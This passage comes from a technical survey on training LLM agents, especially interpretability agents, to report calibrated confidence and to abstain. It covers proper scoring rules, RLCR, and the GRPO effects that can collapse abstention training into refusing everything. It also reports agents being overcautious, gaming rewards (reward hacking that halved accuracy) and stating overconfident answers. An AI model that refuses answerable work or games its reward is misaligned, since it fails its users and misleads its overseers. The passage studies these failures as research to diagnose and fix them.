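No published work seems to have tested prompted confidence or abstention on an interpretability agent, so the evidence must come from other kinds of work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for confidence. All three produced confidence scores well above the agents' success rates, but the scores were still useful for ranking. The failure of written confidence scores on oracles therefore may not carry over to agents, and a fair baseline should include a prompted score with rescaling.

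Industrial data analysis offers a closer parallel to interpretability work. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an engineer shouldn't calculate how well a factory process meets its specification if the process is unstable. The benchmark includes matched versions of the same decision, with data that made it right to continue in one and wrong in the other.

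Agents chose correctly in 92% of the decisions where they should have continued, but in 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. They often made the wrong choice after they had already found the problem. In 174 errors, the agent recorded a correct failing result and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

The 19% is a harsh measure because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of the report. Experts therefore read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). This error rate is more relevant to someone reading an agent's report, and it is still high. An interpretability agent would make the same kind of mistake if it found that the target model fails on the test prompts,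 then used patching results from those prompts to explain how the model succeeds.

Agents can also be too cautious. *NIBench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if brain-imaging data supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a definite verdict on undetermined claims 18 times and withheld a justified verdict 11 times. GPT-6 Astra had the same overall accuracy but a different balance of errors. The numerical results were reproducible, so the errors came from how the agents weighed them.

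### Permission to stop or say "I don't know"

Peng and colleagues tested whether agents continued only because they thought they had to finish. They added a paragraph saying that "stopping is a complete answer" when a required check fails, and that continuing would earn no credit. The results varied a great deal:

| Agent | Right when it should stop or change course: before → after | Right when it should continue: before → after |
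|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

Twelve of the 13 agents stayed below 50% accuracy on decisions where they should have stopped or changed course. In a follow-up with two agents, the researchers instead gave them the rules for which checks each analysis requires, and the effect depended on the agent. DeepSeek's accuracy on those decisions rose by 25 percentage points, with almost no loss elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra gained 12 points on them, which could have been chance, but lost 42 points on decisions where it should have continued.

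Three OpenAI models did much better on a small set of genetics tasks, making the right decision in 62 of the 72 cases that called for stopping. Their instructions explained what a failed check meant for the next step. When the researchers removed that explanation and left only the thresholds, first-attempt accuracy on stopping decisions fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. The genetics tasks differed from the industrial ones in other ways, but it would be easy to try adding such an explanation to an interpretability agent's instructions.

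Direct tests of "I don't know" responses have used factual questions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that simply telling models to respond this way when uncertain had erratic effects. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell to 29%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

They then tried stating payoffs in the prompt: $+\alpha$ for a correct answer, $-\beta$ for a wrong one and $+\gamma$ for abstaining. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ gains more on average by answering when

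$$p\alpha - (1-p)\beta > \gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.7. A model that followed the payoffs and estimated its own accuracy correctly would be wrong on at most 30% of the answers it gave. The full prompt also included a request for a confidence number and a list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Given this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong.

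But the payoffs seem to have made the model more cautious in general, rather than making it apply the threshold. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 100, the threshold rose to 0.994, yet the error rate stayed at about 42% in the version they used for this test. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40, the best policy was never to answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

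Asking for a confidence number helped the model abstain on the right questions. Without that request, coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers. For GPT-5 mini, however, the simpler method of ranking answers by stated confidence and withholding the lowest worked slightly better than the full prompt at the same coverage. The reported average improvement of 28.7% over the best baseline comes mostly from Llama-3-8B.

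### Consistent errors and missing candidates

High agreement between samples doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat a mistake. The forum post on activation oracles describes a test in which the target model produced the same neutral words after a complete maths problem and after one with information missing, though its internal state differed. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. In another test, it kept answering "10" and "12" to arithmetic problems with very different solutions. Sampling such an oracle twenty times could produce high agreement on a wrong answer.

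For interpretability agents, memory makes this worse. If an agent has read a paper that mislabels head 2.6, every run may return the same wrong label, whatever the experiments show. Resampling also requires many tool calls. Twenty runs of the agent built by Haklay and colleagues would need about 284 per component. Someone would then have to decide whether twenty differently worded explanations describe the same mechanism, which is much harder than matching single words.

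Forced choice avoids the matching problem but needs a list that contains the right answer, which Torrielli and colleagues always had. For an attention head, a developer could list roles such as "copies the previous token" and "copies a name", but a newly discovered mechanism wouldn't be on the list. The confidences can't be used to detect that the right answer is missing, because they always sum to 1. If the oracle assigned each of the 20 candidates a probability a million times lower, every $s_j$ would fall by the same amount and every $c_j$ would stay the same. Adding "none of these" to the list might help, but the secret-word experiments had no null cases to test this on.

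## Rewarding calibrated confidence with proper scoring rules

Resampling and token probabilities show that a model often has usable information about its own reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Training might teach the agent to use that information when it reports its confidence. This requires a reward that is highest, on average, when the agent states its actual chance of being right.

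### Why squared error favours honest numbers

Suppose an agent has finished its experiments on head 2.6, and its claim that the head copies the previous token has a probability $p = 0.6$ of being correct. The agent must choose a confidence $q$ to report. Under the Brier score it loses $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is correct and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

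The choice of $q$ affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $q = p$. When $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. To get below 0.24, the agent would need more evidence that moves $p$ towards 0 or 1.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the trainer penalized the agent by the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome, the expected loss would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$. At $p = 0.6$, this loss falls as $q$ rises, so the agent would do best to claim certainty.

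The Brier score alone gives an agent no reason to make correct claims, since a wrong claim at confidence 0 costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

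Its expected value is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. In the running example, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27, and stating 1 earns 0.20.

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. For any given answer, the best confidence to report is the true probability that the answer is correct, as derived above. Among answers reported at their true probability, the best is the one most likely to be correct, because the expected reward, $p^2$, rises with $p$. If the agent could instead claim that head 2.6 looks for names, with a 0.3 chance of being right, an honest report would have an expected reward of only 0.09. The second result does not hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalties are unbounded, so a deliberately wrong answer can have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

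*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward by considering many readers, each of whom relies on a claim only if its confidence $q$ reaches a personal threshold $t$. A reader who relies on the claim scores 1 if it is correct ($z = 1$) and −1 if it is wrong ($z = 0$). A reader who doesn't rely on it scores $2t - 1$. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is $2qz - q^2$, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. The reward therefore suits a report whose readers differ widely in how much risk they accept.

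The theorem describes the best possible behaviour, and training may stop short of it. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns 0.20 per claim if it always states a confidence of 1, and 0.36 if it learns to always state 0.6, like the flat agent in the ten-claim example. Learning to tell its better claims from its worse ones, as the sorting agent does, raises this only to 0.40. Most of the improvement comes from stating lower confidence on every claim, which may be why Wang, Luo and colleagues saw calibration error fall without any gain in AUROC when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths.

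### Results on question answering

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts in two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question. They removed both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model practised on similar questions with missing, partial and full evidence.

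They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. They also fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that predicted, from the correctness-trained model's reasoning and answer, whether the answer was right.

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, both relevant paragraphs present | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
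| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, neither, one or both removed | Correctness only | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness plus classifier | 46.0% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| | RLCR | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Six other datasets, averaged | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness plus classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The examples with missing paragraphs most resemble an interpretability agent's situation. In one, none of the supplied paragraphs gave the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The correctness-trained model answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French", noted that the paragraphs only listed French and Italian films he had appeared in, and gave a confidence of 0.4. The researchers graded by exact match, so "French" counted as wrong because the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". This reward teaches a model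 to predict the chance that the grader will mark its answer correct, so an agent trained on mislabelled circuits would learn to predict the wrong labels.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to do this analysis, its ECE on ordinary HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

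RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large, and its ECE varied widely between them. On TriviaQA it was 0.06, against 0.38 for correctness-only training, but on CommonsenseQA it was 0.30 against 0.09. The correctness-trained model had a low ECE on CommonsenseQA because it is nearly always close to certain and happened to be right 91% of the time. RLCR's confidence scores were still much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

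The size of the effect also depends on the model. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. RLCR can also reduce accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retrained three models with RLCR on maths problems. Accuracy on maths tests was lower than with correctness-only training, by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, less than 1 for Qwen3-8B and 7 for a Llama model, although calibration improved on all three.

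*RL-ARC* has the model report a second number, its confidence in its reasoning, and adds penalties that link the two numbers. It achieved lower calibration error than RLCR on all three models, but the extra penalties make the reward improper. With both penalty weights set to 1, an agent whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.48. Lowering stated confidence helps when models are overconfident, as these were, but it would make a well-calibrated agent's calibration worse.

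### A separate confidence model, or no reinforcement learning

A trainer who already has a good agent might prefer to leave it unchanged and train a classifier on its traces. On familiar questions, this works about as well as RLCR, and sometimes better. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, but the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Lee and Lee also found that a separate estimator ranked maths answers better. On unfamiliar questions, the order reversed in both papers, though in Lee and Lee's tests of Qwen2.5-7B, neither method ranked answers much better than chance.

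Interpretability is likely to resemble the unfamiliar case, because the labels would come from circuits that people understand and users would apply the agent to circuits that people don't. That favours training the agent to report its own confidence. The classifier also requires running a second large model on every report.

A third option avoids reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model directly on the probabilities it assigns to each number it could write as its confidence. If the model gives probability $w_i$ to writing $i$ per cent, the loss is

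$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The *ConfTuner* loss is the Brier score averaged over all 101 confidence numbers the model might have written. Reinforcement learning compares only the numbers that appear in the sampled reports, whereas this loss covers all of them in one step. On HotpotQA, training with this loss reduced ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

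This loss looks like a good match for activation oracles. Torrielli and colleagues found that the confidence number an oracle writes gives no useful signal, and the loss trains that number. It helps an agent less, because it adjusts only the agent's confidence and doesn't change which experiments the agent chooses.

### The division that causes overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to report calibrated confidence.

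In the running example, suppose every report in a group makes the same claim about head 2.6, with confidence $q$ clustered around the true probability of 0.6. If the claim is correct, raising the confidence improves the Brier term at a rate of $2(1-q) = 0.8$. If it is wrong, raising the confidence worsens the term at a rate of $2q = 1.2$. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two effects are equal ($0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.4 \times 1.2$), so confidence stays at 0.6. But in a tight cluster, the standard deviation of the rewards is proportional to the same rate. Dividing by it cancels the 0.8 and the 1.2, leaving only the probabilities, so the upward effect is 0.6 and the downward effect is 0.4. Confidence therefore drifts towards 1 for claims more likely true than false, and towards 0 for claims more likely false than true.

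Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in a simulation using the logarithmic score. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biology experiments in which researchers disrupt a gene and look for a strong effect on a cell. With standard GRPO, ECE was 0.29. Without the division, it was 0.04, and two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, did equally well. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

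This fault is in one step of one algorithm, not in the scoring rule, and is easy to remove by leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues had already done. The distortion should also be weaker when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because they then share one divisor. An interpretability trainer can't count on getting such mixed groups. If an agent remembers a published label for head 2.6, all its sampled reports may make the same claim and so receive the same verdict.

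### Agents that use tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* is the closest published work to training an agent that gathers its own evidence. In it, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues studied a search agent and a code-writing agent. They first measured how tools change confidence by comparing Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence across their three set-ups, using only questions that the model got wrong in all three.

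| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the agent more confident in wrong answers and code made it less confident, though its confidence in them was still high at 0.87. The researchers point out that search gives no error messages, that the text it returns often shares words with the question, and that the agent treats a search as verification of its answer. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about maths, so the tool and the type of task changed together.

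They then trained the search agents on rewards that combine correctness and confidence. One was a weighted version of RLCR, $z - \lambda(q-z)^2$, with $\lambda$ set to 1 (the original) or 1/3. The other was their own, the margin-separated calibration reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if correct} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Under the original RLCR, a correct answer at confidence 0 and a wrong answer at confidence 0 both earn 0. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with SimpleQA-verified as the unfamiliar test:

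| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| RLCR, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| RLCR, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |

The original RLCR reward barely reduced accuracy in question answering without tools, but it halved accuracy here, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The effect varied by dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose slightly on Natural Questions but fell from 41% to 24% on SimpleQA-verified.

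Xuan and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that strict separation between rewards for right and wrong answers is essential, because RLCR with $\lambda = 1/3$ also separates them. A correct answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. When $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the margin-separated reward is a constant multiple of the weighted RLCR reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. If the two weights differ, the reward is no longer proper. With $\beta_1$ twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 0.6 chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.75. The table does support giving correctness more weight than calibration, but doing so results in an ECE of about 0.3 on familiar questions.

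The researchers trained these agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then gave them live web search. The agents remained better calibrated than those trained only for correctness, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers also trained a code-writing maths agent with the margin-separated reward. Its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 and from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder problems of AIME 2024. The proportional improvement was smaller on AIME, where the agent was wrong more often, which is worrying for interpretability because its open questions are hard.

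### Is activation patching more like search or code?

A patching experiment runs as code, so it can fail with an error, for example when the agent asks for a head that doesn't exist. Khan, Kohli and colleagues found that such errors are common.

But those errors concern the program, not the hypothesis. A patching run that finishes always returns a number, just as a search returns a page. Replacing a head's output nearly always changes the prediction a little, and a drop of 0.08 in the probability of the correct name may be consistent with several explanations of what the head does. An agent that has just fixed three crashes might even treat the first run without errors as confirmation of its hypothesis. Patching therefore seems to resemble code while the agent is debugging and search once it is interpreting results, so overconfidence seems the more likely outcome.

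An agent could make patching a stricter check by writing down beforehand how large a drop the claim requires. If the claim requires a drop of at least 0.1, a drop of 0.02 counts as a failure, just as a crash would. Patching a few unrelated heads for comparison would show how large a drop to expect by chance. Nobody seems to have measured how patching affects an agent's confidence, but a researcher could apply the method Xuan and colleagues used directly, by comparing confidence in wrong claims when the agent has no tools, only attention maps, or patching.

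### Scoring many claims in one report

A report on an attention head contains several claims, and a single confidence for the whole report gives the reader little information about any one of them. If the trainer can mark each claim separately, they can compute a Brier score for each and add up the scores. The expected total is the sum of the expected scores even when the claims depend on each other, so the best confidence to report for each claim is still the probability that it is true.

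Adding the scores also discourages contradictions. "Head 2.6 copies the previous token" can be true only if "head 2.6 takes in information from the previous token" is true, so an agent that gives the stronger claim 0.7 and the weaker one 0.5 is being incoherent. Moving both to 0.6 would lower its total Brier loss in every possible case, from 0.34 to 0.32 if both claims are true, from 0.74 to 0.52 if only the weaker one is, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if neither is.

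However, marking every claim takes a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues tried training Qwen3-4B on maths problems where only the final answer had a label. The model split its solution into steps and gave each step a confidence. The trainer then combined these confidences into one number and scored it against whether the final answer was correct. They tested both multiplying the confidences and taking the lowest.

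Multiplying confidences assumes that steps fail independently, but they found that errors tend to occur together. This could cause serious problems for an interpretability report. For example, ten claims might all rest on the same set of test prompts, with a 0.2 chance that the prompts are flawed and all ten claims are wrong, and a 0.8 chance that all ten are right. Each claim should get a confidence of 0.8. But the whole report is also right with probability 0.8, and ten equal confidences multiply to 0.8 only if each is about 0.98. Training would therefore push the agent to overstate its confidence in every claim.

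Taking the lowest confidence avoids this, because the weakest claim would get 0.8. But the confidences for the other nine claims could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 without affecting the reward.

To test the step confidences, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 mark individual steps on a set of very hard maths problems. AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the lowest confidence. Calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and 0.26 respectively. So the models learned something about their steps from labels on final answers, but much less than they learned about the answers, where their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.86.

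The researchers also examined PPO's critic, a network that estimates during training how likely a solution is to succeed. It was one of the best confidence measures for whole answers, but it failed on individual steps. Its estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. Someone training an interpretability agent would probably have the same trouble using a critic to find which experiment in a trace went wrong.

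Maths solutions are also well suited to a single label, since a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A report on a circuit may have no final answer that depends on all its claims. An agent could be right about where a head attends and what patching it does, but wrong about its role. A single label on the role would then lower the agent's confidence in two correct measurements. Interpretability reports therefore seem to need separate labels, at least for their main claims.

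Wu and colleagues also tested transfer, using the factual questions in SimpleQA and a maths-trained model that gives a single confidence per answer. The model answered only 6% correctly. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, and calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Their description of calibration as a transferable skill is fair for ranking answers by confidence, but a model that is right 6% of the time with a calibration error of 0.46 is still badly overconfident.

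### No direct test on interpretability

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an interpretability agent or an activation oracle with a proper scoring rule. All the calibration results above come from question answering, maths, web search and biology.

The closest attempt is in an appendix to *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained an oracle by reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge whether each answer was specific enough to be wrong, whether it was obviously false, and whether it changed when the oracle received activations from a different context. Scores improved on some tests and fell on others, and the researchers were not confident that the resulting oracle was more useful. They think the main obstacle is getting a judge to tell good answers from bad ones. Using a Brier score as the reward wouldn't remove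 that obstacle, because it depends on the same judgments.

Other work has used reinforcement learning to train explainers for a different goal. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and is rewarded for how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained three of these systems in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the text and the target model's behaviour, but the share of their claims that the source text contradicted or did not support rose to between 78% and 84% by the end of training.

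In one case, the source text gave a singer's real name, and the description correctly said that the text was giving a real name but invented several wrong ones. This reward does not penalize a false detail if the words around it help to rebuild the activation. Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of unsupported claims with a richer reconstruction reward, but that reward still has no term for confidence. Their figure for unsupported claims is not quite an error rate, because a claim with no support in the text might still describe something the target model represents.

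*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two training data mixes for an activation oracle. The new mix raised AUROC for detecting reward hacking from 0.81 to 0.95 but lowered the average over five tests from 0.85 to 0.82. Neither figure measures how well calibrated the oracle's scores are.

A small first direct test could use the secret-word task, which has exact answers. A trainer could apply RLCR or the *ConfTuner* loss to an oracle on some words and test it on others. The training would be justified only if the oracle's written confidence ranked answers on new words better than its answer probability already does, without a loss of accuracy. A lower ECE would not be enough, since rescaling can achieve that with a few labelled words.

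The same test on an agent would take far more computation. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question. Haklay and colleagues reported 14 tool calls per component, so 32 reports on one attention head would take about 450 calls, and 32 reports on each of the 143 components in their six circuits would take about 65,000. Those calls would cover only 143 labelled components, some with doubtful labels, whereas the HotpotQA result used 20,000 questions.

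## Rewarding abstention

A proper scoring rule rewards an agent for attaching an accurate probability to a claim, but the agent still has to make the claim. Many trainers instead let the agent abstain. The agent receives 1 for a correct claim, a penalty of $-\lambda$ for a wrong claim, and 0 for abstaining.

If a claim has probability $p$ of being correct, making it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\lambda = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

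This is better than abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong claim puts the threshold for making a claim at 0.5, and a penalty of 4.5 puts it at 0.82. Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of being right that head 2.6 copies the previous token. It should make the claim under the lower penalty, because it would gain 0.2 on average, and abstain under the higher one, because it would lose 1.2 on average. Zong and colleagues wrote similar payoffs into a prompt and found that models responded to them only loosely. Training applies the payoffs directly, so the agent doesn't have to work out the threshold for itself.

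### Results with a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They compared it with a two-way reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". With retrieved documents in the prompt, the results on CRAG were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
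| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about four points. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

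Giving a reward $r$ for abstaining moves the confidence threshold for answering to $(1+r)/2$. When Wei and colleagues lowered $r$ from 0 to −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions. When they raised $r$ to 0.5, it abstained on 33.7%, and accuracy fell to 50.5%.

In one variant, they replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but by the reported scores correct answers fell to zero, so the model must have abstained on about 96% of questions. A likely reason is that a rigid checker rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so the model expects less reward from answering than from abstaining. Interpretability has the same problem, because two correct descriptions of an attention head may share hardly any words.

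### How training ends in blanket refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how the three-way reward can teach a model to refuse everything, including questions it can answer. Their analysis requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the threshold.
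- During training, the model can choose to abstain instead of answering.
- The choice depends on parameters that all questions share, through an internal signal with a limited range. A push towards abstaining on hard questions therefore spreads to easy ones.

Suppose an agent can make 100 claims about attention heads. It has a 0.25 chance of being right on 80 of them and a 0.95 chance on the other 20, and the penalty for a wrong claim is 4.5. Averaged over all 100 possible claims, the agent earns −2.36 if it makes every claim, 0.145 if it makes only the 20 good ones, and 0 if it makes none. An agent that goes from claiming everything to claiming nothing gets 94% of the possible improvement. The trainer would see average reward climb steeply and then level off, as it does in a successful run. Only a plot of coverage, the share of questions on which the agent makes a claim, would show that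 the agent had stopped making claims.

Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One might expect this penalty to prevent the collapse. To see why it doesn't, let $P$ be the probability that the agent makes a claim, and write it as $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, so that training adjusts $v$. The original model had the value $v_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. For one claim, the push on $v$ is

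$$P(1-P)\,\Bigl[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\Bigr]$$

The first two terms in the brackets come from the reward, and the last comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the agent back towards the original model. All three are multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the agent makes a claim half the time but only about 0.001 when it makes one in a thousand times. The effect of the reward shrinks because the agent almost never makes a claim that could be rewarded. The pull from the KL penalty weakens too, because the penalty is averaged over the agent's current behaviour, which almost never includes a claim.

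The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. If the original model answered 88% of questions, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.1$. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, while the agent in the example gains 2.36 in reward by refusing everything. Che and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the answer rate from falling to nearly zero, but standard training doesn't do this.

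### Why dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can make confidence scores drift to extremes, can also cancel the extra penalty for wrong claims. Suppose the agent rarely makes claims, and only one report in a group of ten does. If the claim is correct, its reward is 1 and the other nine rewards are 0, so the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the claim's advantage is $(1 - 0.1)/0.3 = 3$. If the claim is wrong, its reward is −4.5, so the mean is −0.45, the standard deviation is 1.35, and the advantage is $(-4.5 + 0.45)/1.35 = -3$.

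The division cancels the penalty of 4.5 when claims are rare, at a rate below about one per group. A wrong claim then counts exactly as much as a correct one, so the threshold for making a claim is a 0.5 chance of being right, whatever penalty the trainer chose. When claims are more common, the division changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. Training therefore makes a claim with a 0.7 chance of being right more frequent when it is rare and less frequent when it is common, until it settles at a rate that depends on the size of the group.

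When every report in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Some trainers discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that discarding them doesn't prevent the collapse. Training takes fewer, larger steps, but the expected change to the model per generated response stays the same.

### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. The model was usually wrong on four fifths of the questions and right at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They omitted the division by the standard deviation to rule it out as a cause.

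The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs, although the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to respond. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, on a fixed test batch, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

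In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, then answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. It partly recovered before step 8,000. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. The theory predicts such late recoveries but gives no useful estimate of when they will happen, and few trainers would wait 6,000 steps for one.

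The researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse, and both models come from the same family. The two-token choice is also artificial, because an interpretability agent would abstain by writing in its own words, at the end of a long report, that its evidence was too weak.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a collapse without such a device. Their models simply wrote that they didn't know. They used the three-way reward with a penalty of 1 on Natural Questions. With 64 questions per batch, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total refusal, but accuracy still dropped early in training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores above average. Early in training, these groups far outnumber those in which a correct answer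 scores higher than abstaining.

### Why TruthRL succeeded

Che and colleagues don't think their results contradict those of *TruthRL*. At a penalty of 1, the threshold is already 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation can't change it. Retrieved documents also probably raised average accuracy enough that answering every question no longer lost reward.

The published figures broadly support this. The table combines results from Wei and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues, who used the same reward. It orders the results by how often the untrained model was right when it answered.

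| Model and questions | Right when answering, before training | Abstained after training | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 47% | 45% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 39% | 66% | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% | −11.1 |

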